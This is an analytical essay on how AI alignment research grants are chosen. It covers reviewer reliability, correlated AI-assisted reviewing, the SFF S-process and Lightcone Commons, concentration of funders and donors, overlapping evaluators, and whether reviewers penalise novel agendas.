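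Opinions also spread once reviewers can see them, as in panel meetings. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, shows panel members the outside reviewers' scores and comments before asking for their own preliminary scores. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) examined 2,267 of its applications and found that outside reviewers' scores correlated at 0.24 with one another, while panel members' scores correlated at 0.38. Panel members scored only shortlisted applications, whose narrower range of quality should have lowered their agreement. Thelwall and his colleagues think panel members may use the scale more consistently because each reads many applications. But panel members had also all read the same reviews, which would raise their agreement whether or not the reviews were right.

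Funders that share a donor can make the same decisions even if their reviewers never communicate. If four of five grant programs depend on one donor and that donor leaves an area, applicants in that area lose four possible sources of money. Program staff who want their budgets renewed may also avoid proposals they expect the donor to dislike. If the donor's opinion determines what those four programs do, an applicant faces two independent decisions rather than five. With a 20 per cent chance of approval in each, the chance of at least one grant is 36 per cent with two decisions, compared with 67 per cent with five.

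### The same AI reader everywhere

AI tools could make reviews more alike without the reviewers knowing it. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured how often reviewers of the same paper raised the same problems at ICLR, an AI conference. It defined overlap as the number of problems two reviewers shared, divided by the number on the shorter of their two lists. Overlap rose from 12.0 per cent in reviews for the 2026 conference to 21.3 per cent in those for 2027. Reviewers did not list fewer problems, but a third review of a paper added an average of 5.5 new ones, down from 6.1.

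AI-written text seems to be part of the explanation. Two reviews of the same paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more when a detector flagged both as written or edited with AI than when it flagged neither. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8 to 14.5 per cent. Some of those reviewers may have used AI in ways the detector missed, for example to summarise the paper before writing a review in their own words. Gusev does not claim that AI use caused the rise. The study also did not test whether the repeated criticisms were correct, so some of the increase could come from AI helping more reviewers to notice the same real flaw.

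AI reviewers may also share errors. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. So AI reviewers respond to something in a paper that people mostly don't reward. They may be detecting quality that people overlook, or they may share a weakness, but in either case a second AI review adds much less than a second independent opinion.

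For a single funder, replacing one of several human reviewers with a model might do little harm. In Thelwall's study, scores from Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized model, correlated at 0.19 with an individual reviewer's scores, not far below the 0.24 between two reviewers. The model read only two sections of each application, so it might have done better with the whole text. A model that makes different mistakes from the human reviewers could even add independent information. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 300 ICLR papers. The models' reviews more often criticised missing comparisons with existing methods, while the human reviews more often raised the amount of computing required.

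The danger is greater if many funders adopt the same model, particularly for triage. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" already uses language models to identify proposals unlikely to succeed, with a quick human check to catch mistakes. Suppose such a screen wrongly rejects 30 per cent of sound but unusual proposals. If five funders use screens with independent errors, the chance that all five reject such a proposal, so that no human reviewer scores it, is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. If all five use the same screen and it gives the same result each time, the chance is 30 per cent.

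AI summaries could do similar damage less visibly. If every reviewer starts from the same summary, and it leaves out the argument for an unusual method, they may all object that the applicant never justified the method. Their reviews would look independent because each reviewer wrote their own. Thelwall and his colleagues recommend that funders watch for effects on whole fields, including applicants writing for the model instead of for experts. They also suspect that human experts are more open to newly emerging problems, which matters most in a field that changes quickly.

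### Fields that lose a leading scientist

The ideas that a field's shared opinions keep out are hard to observe, because most of the work never appears. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for such work by studying what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active in research. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had been publishing with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

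After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison subfields, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its central questions but cited different and more recent research. Their papers were also unusually well cited. The number among the most-cited 1 per cent rose by 38 per cent, while the number among the least-cited quarter did not increase.

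Azoulay and his colleagues think it more likely that outsiders chose not to challenge a dominant figure than that the stars blocked them from grants and journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on an NIH study section and another three edited journals. Entry by outsiders also rose by about 13 per cent after the death of a more highly cited star, but after the death of a less cited one it rose by only about 4 per cent, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

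The stars' collaborators may have had more direct control. Azoulay and his colleagues divided the subfields of the more highly cited stars by how much influence the surviving collaborators had.

| Collaborators' influence | Change in outsiders' papers, less influence | Change in outsiders' papers, more influence |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on NIH study sections | +14% | −8% |
| Journal editing (estimated from editorials written) | +16% | +9% |
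| Share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

Outsiders entered less in all three cases where collaborators had more influence, but the evidence is only suggestive. The gaps for journals and funding are small enough to be due to chance, and the −8 per cent is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Subfields with influential collaborators may also differ in other ways that discourage newcomers.

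A dominant scientist can therefore limit what a field explores without reviewing any proposals, if potential applicants expect the field to side with that scientist. The newcomers' papers were highly cited, which suggests that at least some of the missing ideas were good, though citations also reflect which topics are popular.

The newcomers published no more in total than before, so their papers in the new subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Science as a whole may therefore not have lost out while the stars were alive. Azoulay and his colleagues suggest that gatekeeping may help a young field by letting researchers build on shared assumptions and methods, and they decline to draw policy conclusions. They also warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. Biomedicine has many scientists in neighbouring subfields who can move in when an opportunity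 appears, and a much smaller field may lack them.

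## Who decides on AI alignment grants, and how

Alignment funders all choose grants differently from an NIH study section. At the largest funder, employees look for projects and decide which to support. Two others invite outside evaluators, who each direct part of the donors' money and don't have to agree. A proposal with one strong supporter and several critics could therefore fail at one funder and win a large grant at another.

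### Staff judgment at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Its staff usually find grants through their own research rather than through applications, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Of its 119 grantmaking employees, 43 work on AI-focused teams. In 2025 its two main funds for this work listed 232 grants worth $409 million, averaging about $1.8 million. Manifund is a small funder, and describes many figures in the bulletin as best guesses from public information.

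Applicants can respond to a few open calls. One covers training programs, events and other work that helps the field grow, with decisions within three months. Another, launched in September 2026, offers funding of $200,000 to more than $200 million to people who want to start new AI safety organisations. Staff make the decisions here too.

Coefficient has published six considerations for AI governance grants, including the applicant's track record, strategic judgment and cost-effectiveness. Staff weigh these together rather than scoring each one. Nobody can calculate how often two Coefficient grantmakers would agree unless they record separate scores internally, as NIH reviewers do. A rejection letter that one applicant published in 2025 contained praise for the group's policy ideas and doubts about its political skills, but no scores.

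Finding projects through staff research also hides some rejections. If a grantmaker hears about a researcher's idea and decides not to follow it up, the researcher may never know that anyone considered it, and a later study of rejected applications would miss the case.

The staff have time to investigate. Dividing 232 grants among 43 people gives about five each per year, although this leaves out the proposals they turned down and their other work.

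### The S-process, step by step

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 as a way to give away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It recruits part-time evaluators, called recommenders, for each round instead of using permanent grantmakers. In 2025 there were twelve: six in the Main Track, three in a track concerned with freedom, and three in one concerned with fairness.

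The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes the central algorithm, and Manifund describes how applicants now enter a round. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. The applicant asks for a Speculation Grant, a faster grant outside the main round. About 40 people each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for these, and winning one guarantees the application a place in the main round. More than 95 per cent of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one.
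2. Each evaluator draws a curve for each application they assess. It shows how much good the first dollar would do, how quickly the benefit of further dollars declines, and at what amount more money would be useless.
3. Software simulates the grants. The evaluators take turns, and on each turn the software gives a small sum to whichever application that evaluator's curves rank highest. The next dollar to that application is then worth less.
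4. The evaluators vote on which applications to discuss, hear one another's arguments and revise their curves. The software then recalculates the grants.
5. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators themselves, which determine how much money each one directs. The donor can also adjust the final amounts.

Suppose evaluator A can direct $160,000 and evaluator B $60,000. A values the first dollar to project X at 10 points and the first dollar to project Y at 5. B considers X worthless and values the first dollar to Y at 8. Every $20,000 that a project receives, from either evaluator, lowers the value of its next dollar by one point.

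B gives the whole $60,000 to Y, which reduces Y's value to A from 5 to 2. A then funds X until its value also falls to 2, which takes all $160,000. Without B, A would have given X only $130,000 and Y the other $30,000, so B's support for Y has raised X's funding by $30,000. X receives most of the money, although B thinks it worthless.

SFF says it designed the S-process to favor projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone likes. In this respect it resembles a golden ticket, but an evaluator who gives more to one project has less for the others, and colleagues can point out a flaw before the money goes out.

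### How the rule works in practice

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 grants worth $34.33 million and shows which track's evaluators recommended the money. For 30 of the grants, a single track's evaluators recommended all the money. SFF recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio even though at least two evaluators publicly disowned that recommendation.

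SFF also creates a simulated evaluator by averaging the evaluators' curves. In 2025 this "Synthetic Mean Recommender" directed $3.58 million, including $676,000 of the $919,000 for the research group FAR AI. It gave nothing to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which received $1.56 million from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track. The average evaluator may still have valued MIRI, since the simulation may give nothing to a project that already has enough money from other evaluators.

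An evaluator's enthusiasm also has little effect unless the donor trusts that evaluator. SFF expected the three Freedom Track evaluators to direct $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but they directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the six in the Main Track. The allocation therefore depends heavily on how one or two donors judge a dozen evaluators.

Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor for 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated that the Main Track would distribute $10 million to $20 million, and the track distributed $13.49 million. The Freedom Track again far exceeded its estimate, distributing $31.22 million rather than $2 million to $4 million. As of October, the round totaled $63.13 million across 115 grants, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz.

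An evaluator's support doesn't guarantee a grant. In the 2026 round, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, declined to handle some applications that evaluators had recommended. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. SFC says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

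SFC also asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. It later said that the panel had no decision-making power and that earlier messages had wrongly described it as able to approve or veto grants. SFC has named four of the panel's members, and three of them (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) had received SFF recommendations in 2025. After announcing the results, SFF withdrew one recommendation because of the applicant's public statements.

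### An evaluator's account

In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Stein-Perlman (2026) describes serving as a Main Track evaluator in that round. SFF told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. In one task, evaluators had an hour to rate their interest in 150 to 200 applications, or 18 to 24 seconds each. Stein-Perlman doesn't recall reading any application in full, and says evaluators often relied on AI summaries.

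Some evaluators also drew curves that didn't match their opinions. One experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. After Stein-Perlman questioned this, the evaluator raised the limit for some applicants. An evaluator from the round who thought they might be the person in question commented on the post that the original figure had made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the criticism.

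SFC replied that evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in the previous round, but form opinions on only 50, and that they could divide the detailed work. It also said that it had approved more than $8 million in Speculation Grants in April and May, so some applicants did not have to wait five months for a decision. It argued that a shorter application form would attract more careless applications.

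The reply corrects several details, but evaluators still have little time for each proposal. If an evaluator spends one of the 30 hours skimming, the remaining 29 allow about 35 minutes for each of the 50 proposals, including meetings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports sometimes spending several times the expected 30 hours on SFF rounds and still feeling short of time. Mowshowitz considers Stein-Perlman's specific criticisms valid but views the process positively overall. Stein-Perlman also thinks SFF does much more good than harm, and guesses that its grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money.

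Both have since become evaluators for Lightcone Commons, which competes with SFF for donors' attention, so they have some stake in the comparison. But SFC's own figures support the complaint about workload.

The misdrawn curves add noise that simpler scoring systems largely avoid. Most people can understand what a 3 means on a scale from 1 to 9, but fewer can say how much good an organisation's second million dollars would do. The algorithm still treats their answers as exact.

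### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, uses a version of the S-process with many donors. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join. Donors can direct money to projects themselves or rely on evaluators, in whatever order of preference they choose.

Donors who want to support the same project share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. Suppose one donor with $10 million would give a project up to $90,000, and another with $5 million would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $90,000 two to one, so the first donor pays $60,000 and the second $30,000. The second donor then pays the remaining $60,000 alone.

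Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their interests, a change that Mowshowitz hopes will prevent the overload at SFF. Evaluators also receive a fee of 2 per cent of the money that donors direct through them. The platform expected its first round to distribute about $45 million. If all of it went through the fifteen evaluators at the full rate, they would earn $900,000 in total, or an average of $60,000 each. The fee may allow experts to give the work more time, but it also gives them a reason to impress donors.

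Donors who don't have an evaluator they trust must choose among evaluators they don't know. Habryka suggests that they spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching the evaluators debate. According to the Lightcone Commons website, donors can see all the applications and nearly all the evaluations before committing any money. The platform also encourages evaluators to show one another their work, which helps them catch mistakes but makes their opinions less independent.

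No donor or evaluator can block a grant that another donor wants to make. Lightcone Commons can refuse to process the payment, but the donor can then send the money directly.

Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* asks applicants what they are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and for some logistical details. By default, every donor and evaluator on the platform can see the answers, as can "direct grantors", whom donors have authorised to make immediate grants on their own. Applicants no longer have to approach each person separately, though these funders and evaluators will all read the same application and may read the same evaluators' notes.

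### The Transformative AI Fund

For years, individual researchers with small projects could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that it paid 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, and accepted 37 per cent of applications. By 2025 it was making 20 grants a year, worth $1.2 million in total.

EA Funds closed the LTFF in August 2026 and launched the Transformative AI Fund in its place. The new fund makes early-stage grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000. It has one full-time employee, Lowe Lundin, and two part-time advisers, and started with about $0.9 million from the LTFF. As of 1 November it had not published any grants, so its choices can't be judged yet.

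The LTFF sent its unresolved applications and most of its remaining money to the first Lightcone Commons round, which used a different decision rule. At the LTFF, a lead evaluator scored each application from −5 to +5, others could add scores, and the average had to exceed a threshold, at one point 2.9. An application with scores of 5 and 0 would have averaged 2.5 and fallen short of that threshold. At Lightcone Commons, the evaluator who gave it a 5 could fund it alone if donors had given that evaluator enough money.

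BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now meets some of the demand for small grants. It had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, nearly all of them that year. Most were "rapid grants", which averaged about $3,000 and took an average of five days to decide. Some of BlueDot's money comes from Coefficient, which gave it $25.6 million over three years. In September, Coefficient also handed BlueDot its program for people changing careers.

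### A more conventional competition

The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), selects projects in a way closer to traditional grant review. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes an open call that attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. They then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding.

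An applicant therefore had at most a 7.5 per cent chance of funding at the start, but a 59 per cent chance once shortlisted. Most of the selection happened before the in-depth expert review, as with triage at NIH. The clearest difference from Coefficient's usual method is that a researcher unknown to the funder could read the criteria beforehand and apply by a deadline.

### How concentrated the money is

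Manifund's table makes it possible to estimate how much of the field's philanthropic money each funder controlled in 2025.

| Funder | 2025 giving, $ million | Share of listed total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% |
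| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% |
| Total | 566.2 | 100% |

A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squared shares. If N funders were the same size, each would have a share of 1/N and the sum would be 1/N. Dividing 1 by the sum therefore gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. For these eight funders, the sum is 0.541, and 1/0.541 is about 1.85. By this measure, they were slightly more concentrated than two funders of equal size.

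These totals cover much more than alignment research, including governance, security, training programs and, in Coefficient's case, a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field. With that figure, its share falls to 69 per cent and the equivalent number of funders rises to 2.0. Neither calculation shows how concentrated funding is for a single agenda, such as interpretability or agent foundations.

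The table also counts some money twice. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $1.75 million through Manifund, and both funders' totals probably include it. Longview mostly recommends grants, and other donors make the final decisions. The table leaves out most government funding and what AI companies spend on their own alignment research, so a researcher willing to work at one of those companies has more options than the table shows.

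Funding may be becoming less concentrated, but the evidence is mostly targets and forecasts. Manifund's estimates for 2026 add up to $1.85 billion, with 54 per cent from Coefficient. On those figures, the equivalent number of funders rises to about 3.0. Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, however, and by mid-October its public lists for the two funds showed only about $287 million for 2026. The second-largest figure is $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its AI safety grants and offered no way to apply for them.

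### The same people at several funders

The concentration of money doesn't measure how independently funders decide, because two funders count separately in the calculation even if they ask the same person for advice. The next table lists Lightcone Commons evaluators who have also worked for another alignment funder, based on published lists such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

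| Lightcone Commons evaluator | Work for other funders |
|---|---|
| Zvi Mowshowitz | SFF evaluator in four rounds, including 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| Scott Alexander | SFF evaluator in 2024 |
| Nate Soares | SFF evaluator in 2025 |
| Zach Stein-Perlman | SFF evaluator in 2026 |
| Oliver Habryka | Former LTFF grantmaker |
| Caleb Parikh | Former head of the LTFF, head of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and adviser to the Transformative AI Fund |
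| Lowe Lundin | Head of the Transformative AI Fund |

So at least seven of the fifteen have evaluated grants for other funders in the same small group. The number may be higher, because some SFF evaluators are anonymous. The other eight include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Richard Ngo, a former policy researcher at OpenAI.

Some evaluators also lead organisations that seek grants. Soares is president of MIRI, for which SFF recommended $1.61 million in 2025. Nearly all of that came from the Freedom Track, and Soares served in the Main Track, so these figures aren't evidence that Soares directed the money. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates Lightcone Commons. SFF recommended $1.31 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, also in 2025.

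People with this much experience know the applicants and can remember which projects failed. A field with few experts would struggle to replace them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has made some effort to look further, by publicly inviting suggestions for evaluators before its 2026 round.

There is also overlap outside these two platforms. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and Ajeya Cotra, a former program director at Coefficient, sit on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' program on trustworthy AI. Zhang's fund and Schmidt Sciences both contribute to the Alignment Project.

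### The same donors behind several channels

Moskovitz is a main source of Coefficient's money and provided 46 per cent of the 2026 SFF round. He also planned to give about $5 million to the first Lightcone Commons round, and Tallinn planned to give about $10 million. Together, this was about 60 per cent of what donors had tentatively offered at launch, but the pair's final share may be smaller because other donors joined or gave more later.

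Tallinn has funded parallel programs before. In the second half of 2023, he was the largest donor to both SFF and Lightspeed Grants, which had different evaluators. Lightspeed set its amounts first, and SFF took them into account to avoid giving applicants too much. Together, the two programs recommended about $760,000 for the LTFF, which made its own grants. An applicant could therefore apply to all three funders and be asking partly for Tallinn's money each time.

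Funders that share a donor can still make different decisions. When Moskovitz gives through SFF, evaluators who don't work for Coefficient propose the grants, so a project that Coefficient's staff dislike can still receive his money if he trusts an evaluator who supports it. Stein-Perlman adds that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, is often happy for other donors to support good projects that it doesn't fund itself. To the extent that other donors do support them, the smaller funders give applicants a real second chance.

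Mowshowitz thinks large regranting organisations are often too cautious and make "correlated mistakes", and hopes the S-process will protect new donors from these organisations. The method lets evaluators act on different opinions, but it cannot create those differences if donors choose evaluators who already think alike.

A fall in donors' wealth can also reduce funding through every channel at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is tied to the value of AI companies. If so, a crash in AI shares could reduce funding from Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons at the same time, however differently their evaluators think.

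### Where the grantmakers come from

In 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group on AI policy published a census of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF. The group had sought money from these funders, and several had turned it down. The census relied on LinkedIn profiles and the funders' own staff biographies.

It found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. One person had spent a decade managing fundraising at mainstream charities, three had worked at such charities as team leaders or front-line staff, and two had briefly held unrelated jobs. By the same author's count, the funders' teams had four people with a research background or outlook for every political advocate. The author concluded that the funders were likely to favor research over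 advocacy and should score applications against written criteria, as many public funders and foundations do.

The author's position is a reason to treat the conclusion more cautiously than the career histories, which anyone can check. The author sent a draft to the five funders and reported that none of their corrections changed the main argument. But online profiles can omit earlier jobs, and the census did not compare the results of grants made by people with different experience, so it cannot show that grantmakers from mainstream foundations would choose better projects. Written criteria would make decisions easier to check but would not guarantee agreement, since NIH reviewers disagree even when they use detailed scoring guides.

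The census is better evidence that the grantmakers share a professional background, which could lead them to make the same errors. The funders have changed since 2025, with the LTFF gone and new donors arriving, so repeating the census could show whether the newer grantmakers have different backgrounds.

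## Which findings carry over to alignment grants

Alignment funders often publish their grants and sometimes their reasons, but they almost never publish each reviewer's scores, which would show how much reviewers agree. The direct evidence is one small experiment, one public competition and some lists of grants. It helps show which findings from medicine and other sciences are likely to apply to alignment grants, but it cannot replace those findings.

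### Nine grants, valued twice

In 2022 a researcher who studies how to estimate the value of charitable projects asked six people familiar with AI safety to value nine grants. These were all the grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI.

Five of the six estimated the grants' value in two ways. An app showed them pairs of grants and asked how many times more valuable one was than the other. They also filled in a tree of comparisons between each grant and a reference grant of the same kind, and between each reference grant and a year of a well-known alignment researcher's work. Their answers were ranges, such as "1 to 10", meant to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value.

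In many cases, one person's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap. Schmaling and Gallo's reviewers also contradicted their earlier scores, but they were answering the same question twice. Here people answered it in two different forms, so the tools may have caused some of the inconsistency. One participant thought the app worked especially badly for grants that might have done harm.

About a month later the group discussed the grants for an hour. Participants then gave new estimates, some by dividing about 100 points among the nine grants. This time different people's ranges mostly overlapped. For a grant to an Oxford group working on AI governance, the six ranges were 48 to 90, −16 to 54, 41 to 124, 23 to 233, 20 to 180 and 0.1 to 1,000. All six share only the values from 48 to 54, and the last is so wide that it would overlap with almost any estimate.

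Participants may have converged because they learned from one another or because they gave in to social pressure. The experimenter allowed for both and considered the convergence a weak sign of accuracy. The briefing may also have contributed, since it gave everyone the experimenter's own opinions of the grants, which some participants found useful. Dividing points among nine grants is also easier than comparing them in pairs, which may have helped, and one participant thought the group had converged through common sense and by moving points around. The NIH experiment with four panels showed that people who talk to one another can agree closely without agreeing any better with a second group. The experimenter suggested having a separate group value the same grants, which would have tested whether the agreement extended beyond the original participants.

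The experiment supports the claim that individual judgments of alignment grants are unstable, since the contradictions appeared before any discussion. It provides little evidence on whether discussion improves those judgments. Many participants thought that one grant accounted for most of the total value, and one participant attributed 71 per cent of it to the Oxford group. If value is that uneven, the instability matters because failing to recognise the most valuable grant could lose more than misjudging all the others.

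### A public competition and a list of champions

In the summer of 2026, grantmaking.ai, a new public database of funding opportunities in AI safety, ran a competition for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. It received 581 applications and funded 33, or 5.7 per cent. Three people reviewed the applications and could see one another's reviews. The organisers had considered hiding the reviews but decided not to in that round. Agreement between the three would therefore have reflected both their independent judgment and their influence on one another, as it does in a panel meeting.

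At that success rate, the choice of reviewers could matter a lot. If the average of three independent scores has a reliability of 0.5, as in Austria, and the scores follow a normal distribution, a second group of three reviewers would choose only about eight of the same 33 projects. This is a rough estimate that uses a reliability figure from another field, but grantmaking.ai could measure the reliability of its own reviews in its next round, with almost no extra work, by hiding each review until all three are in.

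Winners on Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* page include a public monitor of China's registry of AI systems, hardware sensors that detect what kind of computing a chip is doing, and work to put the mathematics of AI safety into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The topics vary, but a list of winners cannot show whether reviewers favored some kinds of work over others.

Manifund's own regranting program better shows how individual funders choose. Each of its regrantors has a budget and can make a grant without anyone else's support. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists grants from 14 people to 88 projects for the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026. The next table groups the projects by how many regrantors backed them.

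| Regrantors backing the project | Projects | Total, $ thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | about 700 |
| 2 | 12 | about 290 |
| 3 | 7 | about 230 |
| 4 or 5 | 6 | about 750 |

Nearly three-quarters of the projects had a single backer, so one regrantor's support was often enough to fund a project. But nearly two-thirds of the money went to the 25 projects with several backers, led by Forethought, a research group that received $365,000 from five regrantors. Large projects may need several backers because few regrantors could pay for them alone. Regrantors may also influence one another, since they can read each other's comments before deciding. The overlap could also reflect good judgment, since competent regrantors should often like the same excellent project. To separate these explanations, Manifund would need to know which projects each regrantor considered and turned down.

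Breakdowns by agenda have the same gap, and they also go out of date quickly. Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants came to $40 million in 2024 and were on track to exceed $130 million in 2025, according to the page for *Technical AI Safety Grantmaking Q+A with Open Philanthropy's Max Nadeau* (2025). The expected increase was more than twice the 2024 total, so a count of the 2024 grants could be a poor guide to the funder's priorities a year later.

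Fellowships show where new researchers are going. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* sorted the projects of four training programs by research theme and described such projects as "more like a bet than a menu". But mentors choose these projects, and a mentor's choice of project is different from a funder's judgment of a proposal. A survey asking researchers to rank agendas would have a similar limit. It could show which agendas are popular, but a shared error would also make an agenda popular.

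### Are single judgments noisy?

In the sciences, a single reviewer's score usually has a reliability of 0.2 to 0.4, and reviewers who score the same application again two weeks later often disagree with their first score. Alignment funders could do better because their staff can question applicants, ask for a new budget and spend days on a large grant. An open competition may also attract many clearly weak applications, which would raise reliability as measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC).

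But several features of alignment grants should make judgments noisier. In medicine, reviewers agreed least about significance and innovation, and alignment agendas differ most on those questions. Coefficient's grantmakers weigh considerations together instead of scoring them, and SFF's evaluators have to estimate the value of the next dollar given to an organisation. Often only one person's judgment counts. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* notes that a specific person had to review and sign off on each of the grants that fund most organisations on its job board. If that person consults nobody who has read the proposal independently, the relevant figure from science is the reliability of one reviewer, not of an average.

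Funders' own statistics sometimes rely on the untested assumption that evaluators rate grants consistently. After the Long-Term Future Fund raised its funding threshold at the end of 2022, Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new threshold would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants made earlier that year. They noted that this calculation assumed the numerical ratings were consistent. If the ratings were as noisy as those in science, a different evaluator would have rated many of the grants just above the new threshold below it, and many of those just below it above it.

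Much of the noise in alignment funding probably arises before anyone writes a proposal. A Coefficient grantmaker explains in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that most of the job is bringing in better proposals, for example by pitching research agendas to promising researchers. Suppose 200 researchers could do good work and each of two grantmakers has time to contact 20. If their choices are unrelated, their lists will have only about two names in common, and proposal scores won't capture this large disagreement.

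Grantmakers also get little feedback that could make their judgments more consistent. The managers of one fund once wrote that they had discussed only loose ideas for evaluating past grants and didn't know whether or when they would do it. They expected to evaluate some of the grants at most, partly because they lacked time.

This inference is the strongest of the four. Noise appeared in every field where researchers looked for it, and also in the small experiment on AI safety grants. The exact reliabilities do not carry over, because they depend on the mix of proposals.

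### Do reviewers mark down novel agendas?

The evidence that reviewers penalize novel proposals was mixed even in the established sciences, and was strongest for extremely novel ones. To apply it to alignment, we first need to decide what counts as novel there.

Most alignment research may be novel by the standards of an older science. At the medical school, evaluators marked down mainly the most novel fifth of proposals. If every alignment proposal belonged in that fifth, a general dislike of novelty would lower all their scores and leave the ranking unchanged. But reviewers could also judge novelty by the field's own standards and treat its largest agendas as normal. A proposal to read a neural network's internal computations would then count as conventional, while one that denies they can be read would count as novel. Only novelty relative to the field could affect which agendas win, and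 none of the studies of journals or keywords measured it.

Alignment funders often say they want neglected or risky work. Saying so gives such work some protection in review, but not much. The ERC also told its panels to look for risky research, and the Swiss program advertised for breakthroughs but still marked down novel applicants.

Rules that let one person fund a project protect unusual projects better. At Manifund, a single regrantor gave $40,000 to a project called "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models". Three regrantors gave $80,000 to research on "acausal" interactions, in which agents take account of one another's choices without communicating. A panel that averaged scores might well have rejected both. These cases show that unusual projects can get funded, but not that they get funded as often as conventional projects of the same quality.

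Funders could also penalize new ideas through what they ask for. For its large technical call in 2025, Coefficient Giving drew up a list of research areas with its technical advisers and expected to spend about $40 million in five months. It encouraged applications from people who had barely thought about the topics, but a researcher with a different theory of the problem would have had to fit it into one of the listed areas or hope for an exception. Coefficient may have chosen the right areas, but if it missed one, the loss would show up as an absence of proposals rather than as low scores.

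It is plausible that alignment reviewers mark down novel agendas, but the current evidence for this is weak. The claim is most believable for proposals that reject an assumption nearly all the likely reviewers share. The medical studies don't show how large the penalty would be, and funders who corrected for it by adding points to unusual proposals might only be rewarding bad ones.

### Do funders favor familiar people and schools?

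Applicants at NIH and authors at *PLOS ONE* did better when they were close to their reviewers. At the medical school, where evaluators did not know the applicants, evaluators who were closer to a proposal's topic gave it lower scores. The effect on alignment grants therefore depends on which kind of closeness is more common and how much the rules limit its influence.

NIH bars an applicant's close colleagues from voting, whereas some alignment programs rely on personal knowledge because they have few staff. The research group FAR AI says in *Grantmaking* that it has limited capacity to evaluate applicants, so it can consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. A researcher whom no such expert knows therefore cannot get a grant. Open Philanthropy supplied the $12 million for these grants. FAR AI said it planned to add public calls for proposals.

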